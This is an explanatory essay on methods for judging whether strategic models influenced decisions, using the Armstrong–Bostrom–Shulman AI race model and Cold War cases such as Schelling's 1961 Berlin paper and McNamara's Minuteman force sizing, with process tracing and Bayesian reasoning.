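# How to tell whether strategic models influenced decision-makers

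## What it means for a model to influence a decision

A strategic model is an explicit account, in words or mathematics, of how rivals' choices depend on each other. Cold War strategists built such models to work out when one nuclear power would risk attacking another. More recently, researchers have modeled how companies or countries behave when racing to be the first to develop very powerful artificial intelligence. Officials and executives often use the models' terms, so historians, political scientists and public policy scholars have asked whether the models changed what those people did or gave them respectable reasons for what they would have done anyway.

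Avey and Desch's *2011 Policymaker Survey* (2013) asked senior United States security officials whether the theory of mutual assured destruction influenced their work. Of the 217 who knew the theory and answered the question, 56% said it did. An official can say this truthfully even if the theory never changed a budget, deployment or treaty position. Perhaps he learned it as a student, used its vocabulary in memos for twenty years, and always recommended what his predecessor had recommended.

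In the 1960s the United States made it a standard for its nuclear forces that they could absorb a surprise Soviet attack and still inflict unacceptable damage on the Soviet Union, an ability called assured destruction. When two rivals each have this ability against the other, the condition is called mutual assured destruction. The theory holds that war between them is then less likely, because a leader who expects ruin in return for an attack has little reason to launch one. Some of the theory's consequences are not obvious. Deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive an attack, so a submarine that the enemy cannot find may contribute more than several bombers on a known runway, and past a certain point extra warheads add nothing. Defending one's own cities can make matters worse, because it weakens the other side's ability to retaliate and gives it a reason to build more missiles.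 These consequences are useful for tracing influence, because an official is less likely to reach them without the theory.

### Influence as a counterfactual

A model influenced a decision if, without the model, the decision would have been different in content or timing. A model that brought a decision forward by two years influenced it, and so did a model that kept a government from cancelling a programme. Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, similarly describe the strictest sense of research use as a study leading people to decisions they would not otherwise have made.

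Some scholars use a looser definition. Haunschild, Williams and Bornmann (2025), in *The influence of public policy and administration expertise on policy*, also look for a shift in the content of policy, but they include symbolic and political uses of research in that shift and treat references in policy documents as a proxy for influence. This is reasonable for counting citations across a large database, but it doesn't distinguish a model that produced a decision from one cited to support a decision made on other grounds, since policy documents can reference both.

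Under the counterfactual definition, a claim of influence has to name the decision and whoever made it. Suppose a defence secretary has made up his mind on other grounds and then uses a model to win over Congress. The model did not influence his choice, but it did influence Congress's choice if Congress would otherwise have refused the money. The definition also implies that a model had no influence if, without it, some other argument would have brought the same official to the same conclusion at the same time, even though the official did reason with the model. This is the right verdict for anyone who wants to know what difference strategists make, and it means that an official's sincere account of her own reasoning is not enough to show whether a model influenced her decision.

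### From exposure to a changed world

Many claims about influence are weaker than the claim that a model changed a decision, and readers easily mistake them for it. From weakest to strongest, the possible claims are that decision-makers encountered the model, cited it, shared its vocabulary, changed a belief because of it, changed a decision because of it, and changed the world as a result.

Exposure means only that the model reached the decision-maker, which doesn't guarantee that it had any effect. Dale (2003) recounts in *In Conversation* that in the 1960s the United States government asked Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar of how governments use research, to evaluate a War on Poverty programme. She completed three volumes and heard nothing back. Citation is evidence that somebody thought a model worth naming, though that person may have been a junior drafter adding footnotes just before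 publication. Vocabulary can spread further than citations, since people who never cite a strategist may still talk of a "second strike". But people adopt words more easily than the reasoning behind them. Class notes of a talk by Weiss, in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, record her remark that the new way of thinking research brings is sometimes "primarily about vocabulary".

A changed belief is harder to establish, and it still does not show that a decision changed. An official may become convinced that more warheads add nothing and then lose the argument to the armed services. A changed decision may also leave the wider world unchanged. A government can limit its own missiles because of a theory while its rival, which never accepted the theory, keeps building. Whether using a model makes the world more or less like the model is a separate question, which sociologists study under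 the name performativity.

The rungs also do not always come in order. Weiss's list of the uses of research includes imposed use, in which a rule requires people to apply a finding. Staff who must size a missile force by a formula will apply it whether or not they believe the theory behind it, so a model can change a decision without changing the beliefs of the people who carry it out.

Landry and colleagues tried to measure a similar ladder. They asked Canadian social scientists what had become of their research over the previous five years, and counted a rung as reached if the scholar answered "sometimes" or more often. Of 1,229 scholars, 868 had passed results on to practitioners, 800 thought that practitioners had read and understood them, 630 reported citations, 534 reported efforts to adopt the results, 460 reported an influence on choices and 412 reported applications. The scholars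 were judging their own importance, so the figures for the upper rungs are probably too high. Personal contacts and committee work with users made it more likely that research reached them, but had no detectable effect on the step from effort to influence. Users' receptivity predicted every step up to influence. Evidence that a strategist knew the right people is therefore evidence about the lower rungs, and officials' existing willingness to listen matters much more on the higher ones.

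### Three ways to use research

Weiss is best known for distinguishing between kinds of research use, commonly listed as three: instrumental, conceptual and symbolic. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) credits her with four, including imposed use and a "tactical" use that overlaps with the symbolic. None of the standard examples involves a strategic model, but the categories also apply to such models.

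Instrumental use means applying a finding directly to a decision. The National Research Council's example is the United States census, whose results determine almost mechanically how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. The Council considers such cases uncommon, and Weiss told Dale that research rarely causes a specific bill to pass.

Conceptual use is slower. Research changes how people understand a problem, which may shape later choices. Weiss called this enlightenment and thought it was more common. She studied D.A.R.E., an American programme in which police officers taught schoolchildren to refuse drugs. According to the MIT notes, evaluations found that children who took the course were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers, but school districts kept offering it. About eight years after the first such findings, many of the districts she studied had cut the programme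 back or ended it. Weiss saw this as enlightenment. She also said that teenage drug abuse no longer looked like a crisis by then, which would have made the programme easier to drop whatever the evaluations found. Such long delays make claims of conceptual influence hard to check.

Symbolic use means citing research to support a position already taken. Youth Today's *A DAREing Rescue* (2001) reported that when a government institute contracted for a review of the evidence on D.A.R.E. in 1991, the D.A.R.E. organisation told its state coordinators, before the review had any findings, that the study would "give us ammunition" against critics.

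In practice the categories overlap. Haunschild and colleagues cite a survey in which 40.4% of government respondents rated university research as at least moderately important for instrumental purposes, 59.5% for conceptual ones and 51.8% for symbolic ones. These figures total well over 100%, so many respondents recognised several uses. The National Research Council doubts that users can separate these uses when they explain their own conduct. It also sees a benefit in symbolic use, because once one side argues from evidence, its opponents find that evidence harder to ignore. A model first used symbolically may end up persuading someone, and the counterfactual test then applies to that person's decision.

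### Four other explanations

When a decision agrees with a model and the decision-maker refers to the model, influence is one of five possible explanations. A method for detecting influence has to rule out the other four.

Rationalization is the use of a model to justify a decision reached on other grounds. It is the obvious explanation to consider when a model appears to have influenced a decision, because the political scientist William Gormley, whom the National Research Council quotes with approval, holds that officials' use of research more often reinforces an opinion than changes one. The natural check is whether the decision came before the model's results, though a decision that takes shape over several years may have no clear date.

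A model and a decision have a common cause when the same situation produces both. For example, two hostile states acquire large nuclear arsenals. A theorist looks at them and writes that neither can attack without being ruined, and a president looks at them and grows cautious. The two agree, and may even quote each other, but the president would have been just as cautious without the theorist's work. The theorist may well have published first, so chronology does not help to rule out a common cause. It would help to find a similar situation in which the decision-makers had no access to the model.

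Selection means choosing advisers or studies because they already agree with the chooser. One person in Congress told Weiss that she chose what to read by its author and publisher, and ignored what looked too liberal. Selection can explain why a model's adherents fill a ministry just before its policy changes, but we shouldn't assume it in every case. In a study of mental health officials in the 1970s, Weiss expected them to favour research that fitted their beliefs, but they rated research that challenged their agency's policy as more useful. They were judging how likely they would be to rely on a study, though, not reporting whether they had.

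The last possibility is commissioning, in which the client orders a new study to reach a particular conclusion instead of selecting an existing finding. A contract alone does not prove that this happened. The Research Triangle Institute was contracted to review D.A.R.E., and in 1993 it presented preliminary results that the programme had failed to reduce drug use. It may have mattered that the organisation hoping for supportive findings was not paying for the review. When a think tank's client has a stake in the conclusion, the useful evidence is in the drafts, the correspondence, and what happened to earlier studies that reached unwelcome conclusions.

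### A model of a race to build AI

The second model that a newcomer needs is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where n teams each try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

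A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But with n teams, it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. Gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Safety falls as enmity grows. It also falls as the number of teams grows, because each team wins less often and its own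 corner-cutting can cause a disaster only if it wins. Safety rises with μ, because a higher μ means that skill counts for more relative to corner-cutting.

Information makes things worse. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and when all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind. With full enmity and μ = 2, the authors' formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

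| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is always the safest of the three conditions, but the order of the other two can reverse when enmity and μ are both low. Adding teams generally increases the danger, but reduces it if teams know only their own capability and μ is high enough, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

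### The model and the story

Most talk of an "AI race" refers to a looser story than this model, namely that a rival is close behind and its victory would be terrible, so one must hurry. That story leads to an argument we can call the race rationale, which holds that one must move fast, or be exempt from a limit, because a rival would otherwise win.

The formal model assumes a race and derives what follows, so it cannot support the story's first claim. Its practical lessons also largely point the other way. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations and groups, merging projects, and steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking gains little. But in the model's equilibrium, each team cuts safety because that is its best response to what the others do, and a developer who regards cooperation as hopeless could take that as advice. People can use the same model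 to argue for a treaty or for haste, which is a reason not to infer from a policy's direction whether the model influenced it.

Specific arguments are better evidence of a model's influence than general phrases. A minister who says that her country is in a race may have taken the phrase from the model, a newspaper, the Cold War or a company's lobbyist. If she argues that publishing every laboratory's capabilities would make the race more dangerous, the model is a much more likely source, because few people reach that conclusion from the idea of a race alone.

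## Process tracing: weighing evidence from inside one decision

Nobody can rerun a decision without the model, so investigators have to judge whether the model mattered from the evidence the decision left behind, such as memos, drafts, minutes and the dates on them. Process tracing is a method for doing this one decision at a time. The investigator sets out the possible explanations, works out what evidence each should have left, looks for that evidence, and adjusts her confidence in each explanation. Historians and detectives have long worked in roughly this way. Political scientists named the practice and gave it some rules, partly to stop investigators from collecting only evidence that fits the explanation they already favour.

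### From hypothesis to evidence

In an invented case, a strategist writes a paper arguing that the president should scrap some bombers and buy submarines, and eight months later the president does so. The influence hypothesis is that without the paper he would have kept the bombers or scrapped them later. The rival hypotheses are rationalization, common cause, selection and commissioning, but the investigator has to make each one specific to the case. "The budget office had already demanded the cut to pay for a tax reduction" is a useful rival because it implies a budget document with an early date. "Politics" is too vague to be useful, because almost any document would be consistent with it.

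Next, she lists the traces each explanation would leave, before looking for any of them. If the paper changed the president's mind, it reached him or a close adviser before he decided, and his orders probably contain some of its less obvious recommendations. The rival explanations would leave other traces, such as a budget draft older than the paper, or an earlier memo in which the aide who put the paper on the president's desk already argued for the cut.

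The investigator has to search wherever evidence for the rival explanations would be. If she reads only the strategist's files, she may never see the budget drafts. After the search, she compares how well each explanation predicted what she found. A document that fits the influence hypothesis does not strengthen that hypothesis if it fits the rival explanations equally well.

### Van Evera's four tests

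In the 1990s, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence into four tests, a classification that Bennett and Checkel also use in *Process Tracing*. The tests differ in whether failing to find the evidence would undermine the hypothesis and whether finding it would undermine rival hypotheses.

Straw-in-the-wind evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient to show influence. Suppose the president hosted the strategist for dinner a month before the decision. The dinner fits the influence hypothesis slightly better than its rivals, but presidents have dinner with many people whose advice they ignore.

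A hoop test checks a condition that must hold if the hypothesis is true. If a strategist's argument influenced the president, it must have reached him or one of his advisers before he made up his mind. If it first arrived a week later, the hypothesis is ruled out. If it arrived in time, both the hypothesis and its rivals remain possible.

A smoking gun works the other way round. BetterEvaluation, a website for people who evaluate public programmes, explains the metaphor as finding a murder suspect holding a recently fired gun. Here the evidence might be a private note in which the president writes that he meant to keep the bombers until he read the paper. Such a note would be strong evidence of influence, but few presidents write them, so not finding one would weaken the hypothesis only slightly.

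Doubly decisive evidence settles the question both when it is found and when it is absent. An example would be a complete recording of the only meeting at which the president ever discussed the bombers. If the paper influenced him, the tape should show him changing his mind because of it, and if it didn't, the tape almost certainly wouldn't. BetterEvaluation warns that evaluators rarely get such evidence, and historians of nuclear policy rarely do either.

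The labels can make evidence look firmer than it is. The political scientist Mahoney points out that hoop and smoking-gun tests both become straws in the wind when there is serious doubt about the inference. A former student of the strategist might have explained the argument to the president over lunch, in which case the paper's late arrival would not rule out the argument's influence. And the president might have written his grateful note to flatter the author.

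### The arithmetic

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, expresses the same reasoning in numbers. In the form most useful here:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the model influenced the decision, as judged before the investigator sees a piece of evidence. The posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the evidence if there was influence, divided by the probability of finding it if there was not. A ratio of 1 does not change the odds.

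The numbers in this example are illustrative. Before opening the archive, an investigator estimates a 0.3 probability that a model influenced a decision, which is odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. She plans to look for an internal memo that credits the model with the decision. She estimates a 0.2 probability of finding one if the model influenced the decision and 0.02 if it did not, since officials occasionally credit a model that had no influence. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.02, or 10. If she finds the memo, the odds rise to about 4.3 and the probability to about 0.81.

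If she searches and finds nothing, the ratio is the probability of not finding it under each hypothesis, 0.8 divided by 0.98, or 0.82. The odds fall to 0.35 and the probability to about 0.26. She has learned little, because she expected to find nothing either way.

The four tests correspond to different pairs of probabilities. With the same starting point of 0.3, and illustrative figures for each:

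| Test | Chance of the evidence if influence | Chance if no influence | Probability of influence if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Smoking gun | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The formula also helps with archives that are only partly open. Suppose three-quarters of the files are still secret, so the chances of finding the memo fall to 0.05 and 0.005. The ratio is still 10, so finding the memo is as strong evidence as before. But failing to find it now lowers the probability only from 0.3 to 0.29.

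Analysts can combine pieces of evidence by multiplying their ratios, provided that each ratio accounts for the evidence already counted. A second memo from an official who reached his view separately might also have a ratio of 10, which would raise the probability to about 0.98. If he copied the claim from the first memo, the ratio would be close to 1. This matters in government records, where one person's account of a meeting often becomes the basis for several other documents.

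### When nobody wrote the reason down

Historians disagree about how strongly a failure to find evidence should count against an explanation. Zelikow (2018), in *"Documentary Evidence" and Llewellyn Thompson's Berlin/Cuba Assessment of Soviet Motives*, defended the view that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 largely to help force Western troops out of West Berlin. Don Munton and David Welch had called this by far the least plausible explanation, because no testimony or document connected the deployment with Berlin.

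Zelikow accepted that no document records Khrushchev explaining a connection between the missile base and Berlin, and argued from the timing instead. The Soviets expected to complete the base in November 1962, and they were warning American and West German leaders that they would settle the Berlin question that same month. The Soviet leadership reviewed both plans at a single meeting on 1 July. Zelikow saw only two hypotheses, that the plans were connected or that they coincided by accident. The second would mean that the men running both plans did not understand how one affected the other.

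In Bayesian terms, he was saying that the timing has a high likelihood ratio and the missing explanation has a ratio near 1. The second claim is persuasive, since the notes of the May meeting at which Khrushchev proposed the missiles are very brief. But those notes put the proposal under an agenda item about helping Cuba, which fits the rival view that Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba. Zelikow thinks helping Cuba was mostly a cover story. He also considers only two hypotheses, which is too few. By his own account, Khrushchev was furious in May 1962 at American boasts of nuclear superiority, and that anger could have driven both plans without Khrushchev designing either to serve the other.

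### Schelling's paper on Berlin

Thomas Schelling's July 1961 paper on nuclear strategy in the Berlin crisis is a good case for trying the method on a strategist. Schelling was a Harvard economist known for treating threats as a form of bargaining. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and NATO could not hold it with conventional forces if the Soviet Union was determined to take it. The United States therefore relied on the threat of nuclear war, and President Kennedy's advisers were working out what he could actually do if the Soviets cut the city off.

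Schelling argued that if the United States used nuclear weapons over Berlin, it should use them to bargain. A few nuclear shots would be meant to convince Soviet leaders that the risk of general war was rising and that they should stop. Commanders should therefore choose targets to send that message rather than to win the battle in Germany, because extra destruction would blur it. This required tight central control, so that no shot sent a message the president did not intend.

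The paper takes up three pages in the State Department's published record of the crisis, in the series *Foreign Relations of the United States*. To influence Kennedy, it had to reach him before he acted, and it passes this hoop test. On 21 July a White House official sent him a reading list, the *Memorandum for the President* (1961), with Schelling's paper eleventh of twelve items, after an intelligence estimate and a general's note on an airlift. The official called the paper "very intelligent" and added that Kennedy would want to start work on these problems in the Defense Department if he found it at all persuasive, because there was still a "hideous jump" there between conventional war and a single all-out nuclear blast.

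That covering note is evidence for both influence and selection. In it, the official proposed that the paper should prompt new work, as one would expect if it was starting to influence decisions. But the word "still" suggests that he was already unhappy with the war plans, and he may have passed the paper on because it supported his view.

Historians of the crisis commonly cite a remark by McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, that the paper made a deep impression on the president. This is evidence about Kennedy's beliefs from someone who saw him daily, but it doesn't show that Kennedy acted on the paper. Bundy also reported Kennedy's praise for a paper that led only to a request for comments. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, Kennedy read a 193-page draft on national security policy by the planning staff of his adviser Walt Rostow, and Bundy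 reported that Kennedy thought it "quite a good paper". Kennedy then asked everyone to study it and send Rostow their comments.

### What the Berlin instructions took from it

Three months after the reading list, Kennedy approved a plan that can be compared with Schelling's argument. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that gets government records declassified, officials drew up a "preferred sequence" of responses in early October 1961. The plan was so short that they called it "Poodle Blanket". It began with political, economic and covert measures, then moved to conventional fighting and then to nuclear weapons, from "demonstration" shots up to general war. On 20 October Kennedy sent it to General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, and it became National Security Action Memorandum 109.

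The plan's first nuclear step was "selective nuclear attacks" to demonstrate the will to use such weapons, which is close to what Schelling recommended. The next was "limited tactical employment", which meant using nuclear weapons to gain an advantage on the battlefield, a purpose Schelling had warned against. Kennedy also told Norstad to explain how he would command and control both kinds of attack. So the plan includes Schelling's demonstration and his concern with control, but leaves out the reasoning that connected them. Somebody who had fully accepted his argument would have had trouble justifying the tactical step.

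The features that do match had other possible sources. *Berlin* (1961), another White House paper from the same day as the reading list, included an item on making nuclear war more flexible. Paul Nitze, a senior Defense Department official, was pressing for an early discussion between Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, because he thought questionnaires and directives would accomplish nothing. The paper also reported that the Defense Department and the Chiefs had been studying the control of nuclear weapons in Europe since a report by Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state. Acheson's report predated Schelling's paper, so Kennedy's interest in control is almost no evidence of Schelling's influence.

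Acheson had also already raised the question of nuclear war with Kennedy. In *Report by Dean Acheson*, he insisted that the president decide early and secretly to accept nuclear war if necessary, because otherwise the whole policy would be a bluff. By the autumn, according to the National Security Archive, White House officials and Kennedy himself briefly considered a limited nuclear first strike on Soviet military targets. This differed from Schelling's limited attack because its purpose was to destroy Soviet forces. All these proposals responded to the same problem, which was that existing plans offered little between a losing conventional battle and an all-out strike. This common cause might have produced some kind of limited nuclear option even if Schelling had written nothing.

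Kennedy's advisers also disagreed on the merits. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze opposed limited nuclear options for defending West Berlin. When Kennedy went over the draft sequence with his advisers on 10 October, he asked whether the smaller nuclear steps could be taken without leading to general war. He would have been about as likely to ask this if he had absorbed Schelling's paper as if he had forgotten it, because Schelling himself thought a demonstration would work by creating the danger that matters might get out of hand.

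The index to the State Department's volume, which runs to more than 860 pages, lists Schelling only for the three pages of his own paper, while Acheson and Henry Kissinger, another Harvard strategist who advised the White House, appear many times. Schelling's near-absence is a straw in the wind at most, because an index of names can't show who was borrowing ideas and officials seldom cite sources in their instructions to generals. *Living in the Question?* (Gould, 2003) provides a different kind of evidence, participants' memories collected from meetings at Harvard.

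Norstad then resisted the plan. He drafted his own instructions for his planners and sent them to Kennedy in November. The White House (1961) replied on 5 December, enclosing comments that Kennedy had approved after the State and Defense Departments compared the draft with his policy. Hattori (2009), in *ケネディ政権の柔軟反応戦略に対するノースタッドの異議申し立て*, a study of Norstad's objections, records that on 10 January 1962 Norstad told Kennedy he would not turn the policy into specific orders for the Allied staff. Some of the evidence about their dealings is second-hand, such as the account of their 7 November conversation that opens the State Department's *November–December 1961*, which summarizes what Norstad later told another official.

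Exposure is close to certain. A change in Kennedy's beliefs is plausible, but the evidence for it is mainly Bundy's remark. A changed decision is possible but unproven, and the most likely candidate is the inclusion of a demonstration step in the October plan. The evidence can't show an effect on events, because the crisis never came to nuclear use and Norstad delayed even the planning.

The judgement about the October plan is sensitive to small changes in rough estimates. We start again with a 0.3 probability that Schelling influenced the plan. Suppose it would have included a demonstration step with probability 0.8 if he influenced it and 0.5 if he did not, since others also wanted flexible options. Suppose it would have kept the tactical step with probability 0.5 if he influenced it and 0.8 if he did not. The two ratios, 1.6 and 0.625, cancel exactly, so the probability stays at 0.3. If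 the demonstration step had only a 0.2 chance of appearing without Schelling, the probability rises to 0.52. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that the most important question is how widely officials were already discussing demonstration shots before July 1961.

### The dispute over explicit probabilities

Methodologists disagree about whether researchers should write such numbers down. Tasha Fairfield, a political scientist, and Andrew Charman, a physicist, argue that they should. They treat a probability as the degree of belief that the available information justifies, and ask the researcher to judge how likely each piece of evidence is under every hypothesis on the list. They accept that nobody can assign these probabilities unambiguously. But when two scholars disagree about a case, they say, writing out the likelihoods shows which piece of evidence the scholars disagree about,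 as the demonstration step does for Schelling.

The political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs go further and combine evidence from inside cases with statistics across many of them. In their framework, when a decision followed the arrival of a model, either the model caused the decision or the decision would have happened anyway. This is the same distinction as in the counterfactual definition of influence. A memo is useful evidence to the extent that such memos are more common in one type of case than in the other, and data from many cases can help estimate how useful it is. This is an advance where there are many comparable cases, but there have been very few Berlin crises, and we don't know whether models influenced the decisions in any of them.

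The main objection is that the likelihoods are guesses. Nobody has a sample of presidents known to have followed a strategist, from which to count how many left a memo saying so. A figure such as 0.81 can make a hunch look like a measurement, and an investigator who wants a particular answer can adjust the inputs until she gets it. Defenders reply that a historian who writes that a memo "strongly suggests" influence is making the same guess without letting readers inspect it. I think they are right, though their reply justifies ranges of numbers more than single ones. A conclusion is worth having if it holds under every set of likelihoods that a reasonable critic would accept. Neither the claim that Schelling changed the October plan nor the claim that he had no effect on it meets that standard.

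The other objection, that the list of rivals is never complete, is harder to answer. The probability of finding the evidence if the model had no influence is an average over all the ways there could have been no influence, weighted by how likely each is. In the worked example it was 0.02. Suppose that figure came from rationalization alone, which made up a fifth of the no-influence cases and led to a memo crediting the model in a tenth of those. An investigator who had left rationalization off her list would think the memo impossible without influence, so finding it would make her certain that the model had influence. If she instead learned that rationalization was the only serious rival, the memo would raise her probability of influence from 0.3 to only 0.46.

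Rival explanations can also both be true, as the political scientist Sherry Zaks has stressed. Kennedy's staff may have picked out Schelling's paper because they agreed with it, while the military problem was pushing everyone towards limited options anyway. Evidence for either explanation does not count against the other, so an investigator who treats them as mutually exclusive will miscalculate their probabilities. She can add the combination as a separate hypothesis, but then she has more likelihoods to guess. She still cannot include an explanation that nobody has thought of, and in a case like Berlin that explanation may be in a file that is still classified.

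## Archives: was the decision made before the model was applied?

Historians test for rationalization by comparing the date of the decision with the date the model was first used in the file. The order of these dates can rule out influence in some cases. Schelling's paper reached Kennedy before the October plan, so it could have influenced the plan.

The date of the decision and the date the model was first applied are both hard to establish. In a large weapons programme, a minister circulates a draft, the armed services object, the president approves a revised version, the legislature votes the money, and the process repeats the next year. The decision date that matters is when the disputed option was no longer open, which may be well before anyone signs anything. Dating the model means searching for its reasoning as well as its name, because officials can use an argument for years before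 anyone names it.

Often the model and the decision turn up in the same document, and then dates can't separate them. Three further checks help.

One way to tell is to compare the model's numbers with the decision across successive drafts. If the analysts first calculated a need for 600 missiles, the minister wanted 1,000, and the next draft has new assumptions and a result of 1,000, then the decision shaped the analysis.

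The historian can also look for an option that somebody dropped because it did badly in the model. If a model's results have only ever supported what its users already favoured, the users would probably have done the same without it.

The most demanding check is whether decision-makers ever followed the model against their own interest. When a general cites a theory, we learn much more about whether he believes it if he is giving up bombers than if he is asking for more.

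### The road to 1,000 missiles

The United States Air Force kept its Minuteman intercontinental missiles in scattered underground silos, and in the 1960s their number levelled off at 1,000. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), Desmond Ball traced how the Kennedy administration arrived at its missile numbers and attributed them mostly to bargaining among the Pentagon, the White House and Congress.

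But analysis of the problem had begun before the bargaining. In December 1960 the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which did research for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, finished its Report No. 50. According to *Hope Springs Eternal* (Milne 2017), a dissertation that draws on Ball and the journalist Fred Kaplan, the report's main finding was that beyond about 1,000 Minutemen, further missiles would not increase the damage the United States could do to major Soviet cities in retaliation. The Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers and missiles, was asking for about twice that number. *Memorandum from Col. Chapla to Bundy* records that a colonel on the Chiefs' staff lent Bundy the report's summary in March 1961. Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, heard a briefing on the report and soon asked the Chiefs to review their requirements.

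That September, McNamara proposed in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* (1961) to have 900 Minutemen in silos and 100 mobile ones by mid-1967, with the number in silos rising to 1,100 two years later. The Air Force wanted 2,300 in silos and 300 mobile. McNamara's main argument against the larger force was diminishing returns, since everything the Air Force and Navy proposed would cost about $10 billion more over five years and yield "very little in terms of extra target destruction".

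Kennedy's advisers reviewed the plan in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* (1961), which refers to Taylor in the third person, so a colleague probably wrote it. They reported that McNamara's analysis had "convinced all of us" that he needed no more missiles than he proposed, and most of them thought it justified fewer. Milne, following Ball, writes that White House staff then repeated the calculation and found that effectiveness levelled off at around 450 missiles. By then, McNamara's office was proposing 950. At a December meeting with Kennedy, McNamara said that 950 was the lowest number at which he would "not get murdered" by Congress.

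The planned total for 1969 later rose to 1,300, then fell to 1,200 in 1963. The budget that President Johnson sent to Congress in January 1965 reduced it to 1,000.

### What the 1961 analysis could show

McNamara's staff compared his force with the larger one the services wanted. Such a comparison can show that the larger force isn't worth its price, but not that a force smaller than McNamara's would fall short, so the White House staff could use the same method to argue for 450.

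McNamara's results also supported his conclusion unevenly, because extra missiles added nothing against Soviet cities but could add a good deal against military targets. He had written that after a Soviet attack the American force should strike Soviet bomber bases and missile sites, while holding in reserve weapons that could destroy Soviet cities. For 1967 his staff estimated that his force and the larger one would destroy the same share of Soviet urban industry, 79% on middling assumptions and 68% on pessimistic ones. On pessimistic assumptions, the larger force would destroy 97% of the unprotected intercontinental missile sites, compared with 43% for McNamara's force, and 99% of the bomber bases, compared with 81%.

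General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, had raised a similar objection to an earlier draft. McNamara claimed to reject "minimum deterrence", the doctrine that being able to destroy an attacker's cities is enough. But LeMay complained in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (1961) that the posture McNamara recommended "largely contradicts" that aim. LeMay wanted more missiles, so he would probably have protested whatever the analysis showed, but McNamara's own figures partly support him.

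One adjustment in the same memorandum had nothing to do with the calculations. When the Chiefs complained on 11 September that retiring the old B-47 bombers would weaken the force, McNamara added five wings of B-47s to his recommendation and cited the Chiefs' concern as the reason in a footnote.

### When assured destruction entered the file

The most useful document for the dating test is an October 1963 note to Bundy from his deputy, Carl Kaysen, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States. Kaysen compared the missile plans McNamara had submitted in three successive years with the arguments for them. The totals below include submarine missiles and older land-based ones.

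| Plan | American ballistic missiles | Urgent Soviet targets | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961, for 1967 | 1,987 | 1,225 | Controlled strikes on Soviet forces |
| 1962, for 1968 | 2,163 | 848 | Limiting damage to the United States |
| 1963, for 1969 | 1,972 | 750 | Assured destruction |

Between the first plan and the last, the number of urgent targets fell by 39%, but the number of missiles fell by less than 1%. If analysts had sized the force to hit those targets, it should have shrunk. Kaysen thought the figures might simply be the minimum that the services would accept. He also predicted that Alain Enthoven, McNamara's chief analyst, would respond to his criticism by changing the rationale and leaving the figures alone.

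Assured destruction became the main argument in a Pentagon draft dated 31 August 1963, nearly two years after McNamara had first proposed a force of roughly this size, so it came too late to explain the original number. The argument from diminishing returns could explain it, because the Evaluation Group's report came before McNamara's proposal. That report measured retaliatory damage to cities, as assured destruction does. A historian who searches the files only for the phrase "assured destruction" will therefore date the model to 1963, although the reasoning dates from 1960 or earlier. *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, a 1959 paper from RAND, a research corporation that worked mainly for the Air Force, already criticised people who took 10 million Russian dead as the standard for deterrence.

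McNamara's draft of 13 November 1963 gave the criterion percentages. According to Johnson's budget director, Kermit Gordon, in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (1963), American forces had to be able to destroy 150 cities, 30% of the Soviet population and 50% of its industry in retaliation. McNamara's staff calculated the damage for several sizes of Minuteman force, on both expected and pessimistic assumptions. The pessimistic results in the August and November drafts differ slightly:

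| Minutemen in 1969 | August: deaths / industry | November: deaths / industry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% / 30% | 17% / 30% |
| 950 | 25% / 45% | 29% / 50% |
| 1,000 | not given | 30% / 51% |
| 1,200 | 30% / 51% | 32% / 53% |

McNamara was recommending 1,200 missiles. In August that force produced 30% and 51%, almost exactly the 30% and 50% standard that appears in November. Somebody may have taken the standard from the results of the force it was supposed to justify. But 30 and 50 are also natural round numbers, and the November revision weakened McNamara's case, since 950 missiles now fell only one point short on deaths. Analysts adjusting the model to defend 1,200 would be unlikely to make that change. An earlier draft in which the percentages appear before the results would largely settle the question.

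The standard then changed again, but the force did not. Early in 1965 McNamara told Congress that the United States needed to be able to destroy a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and about two-thirds of its industry. People usually quote a lower standard, which *Tailoring Deterrence* (Faris 2025) gives as 20 to 25% of the population and 50% of industry.

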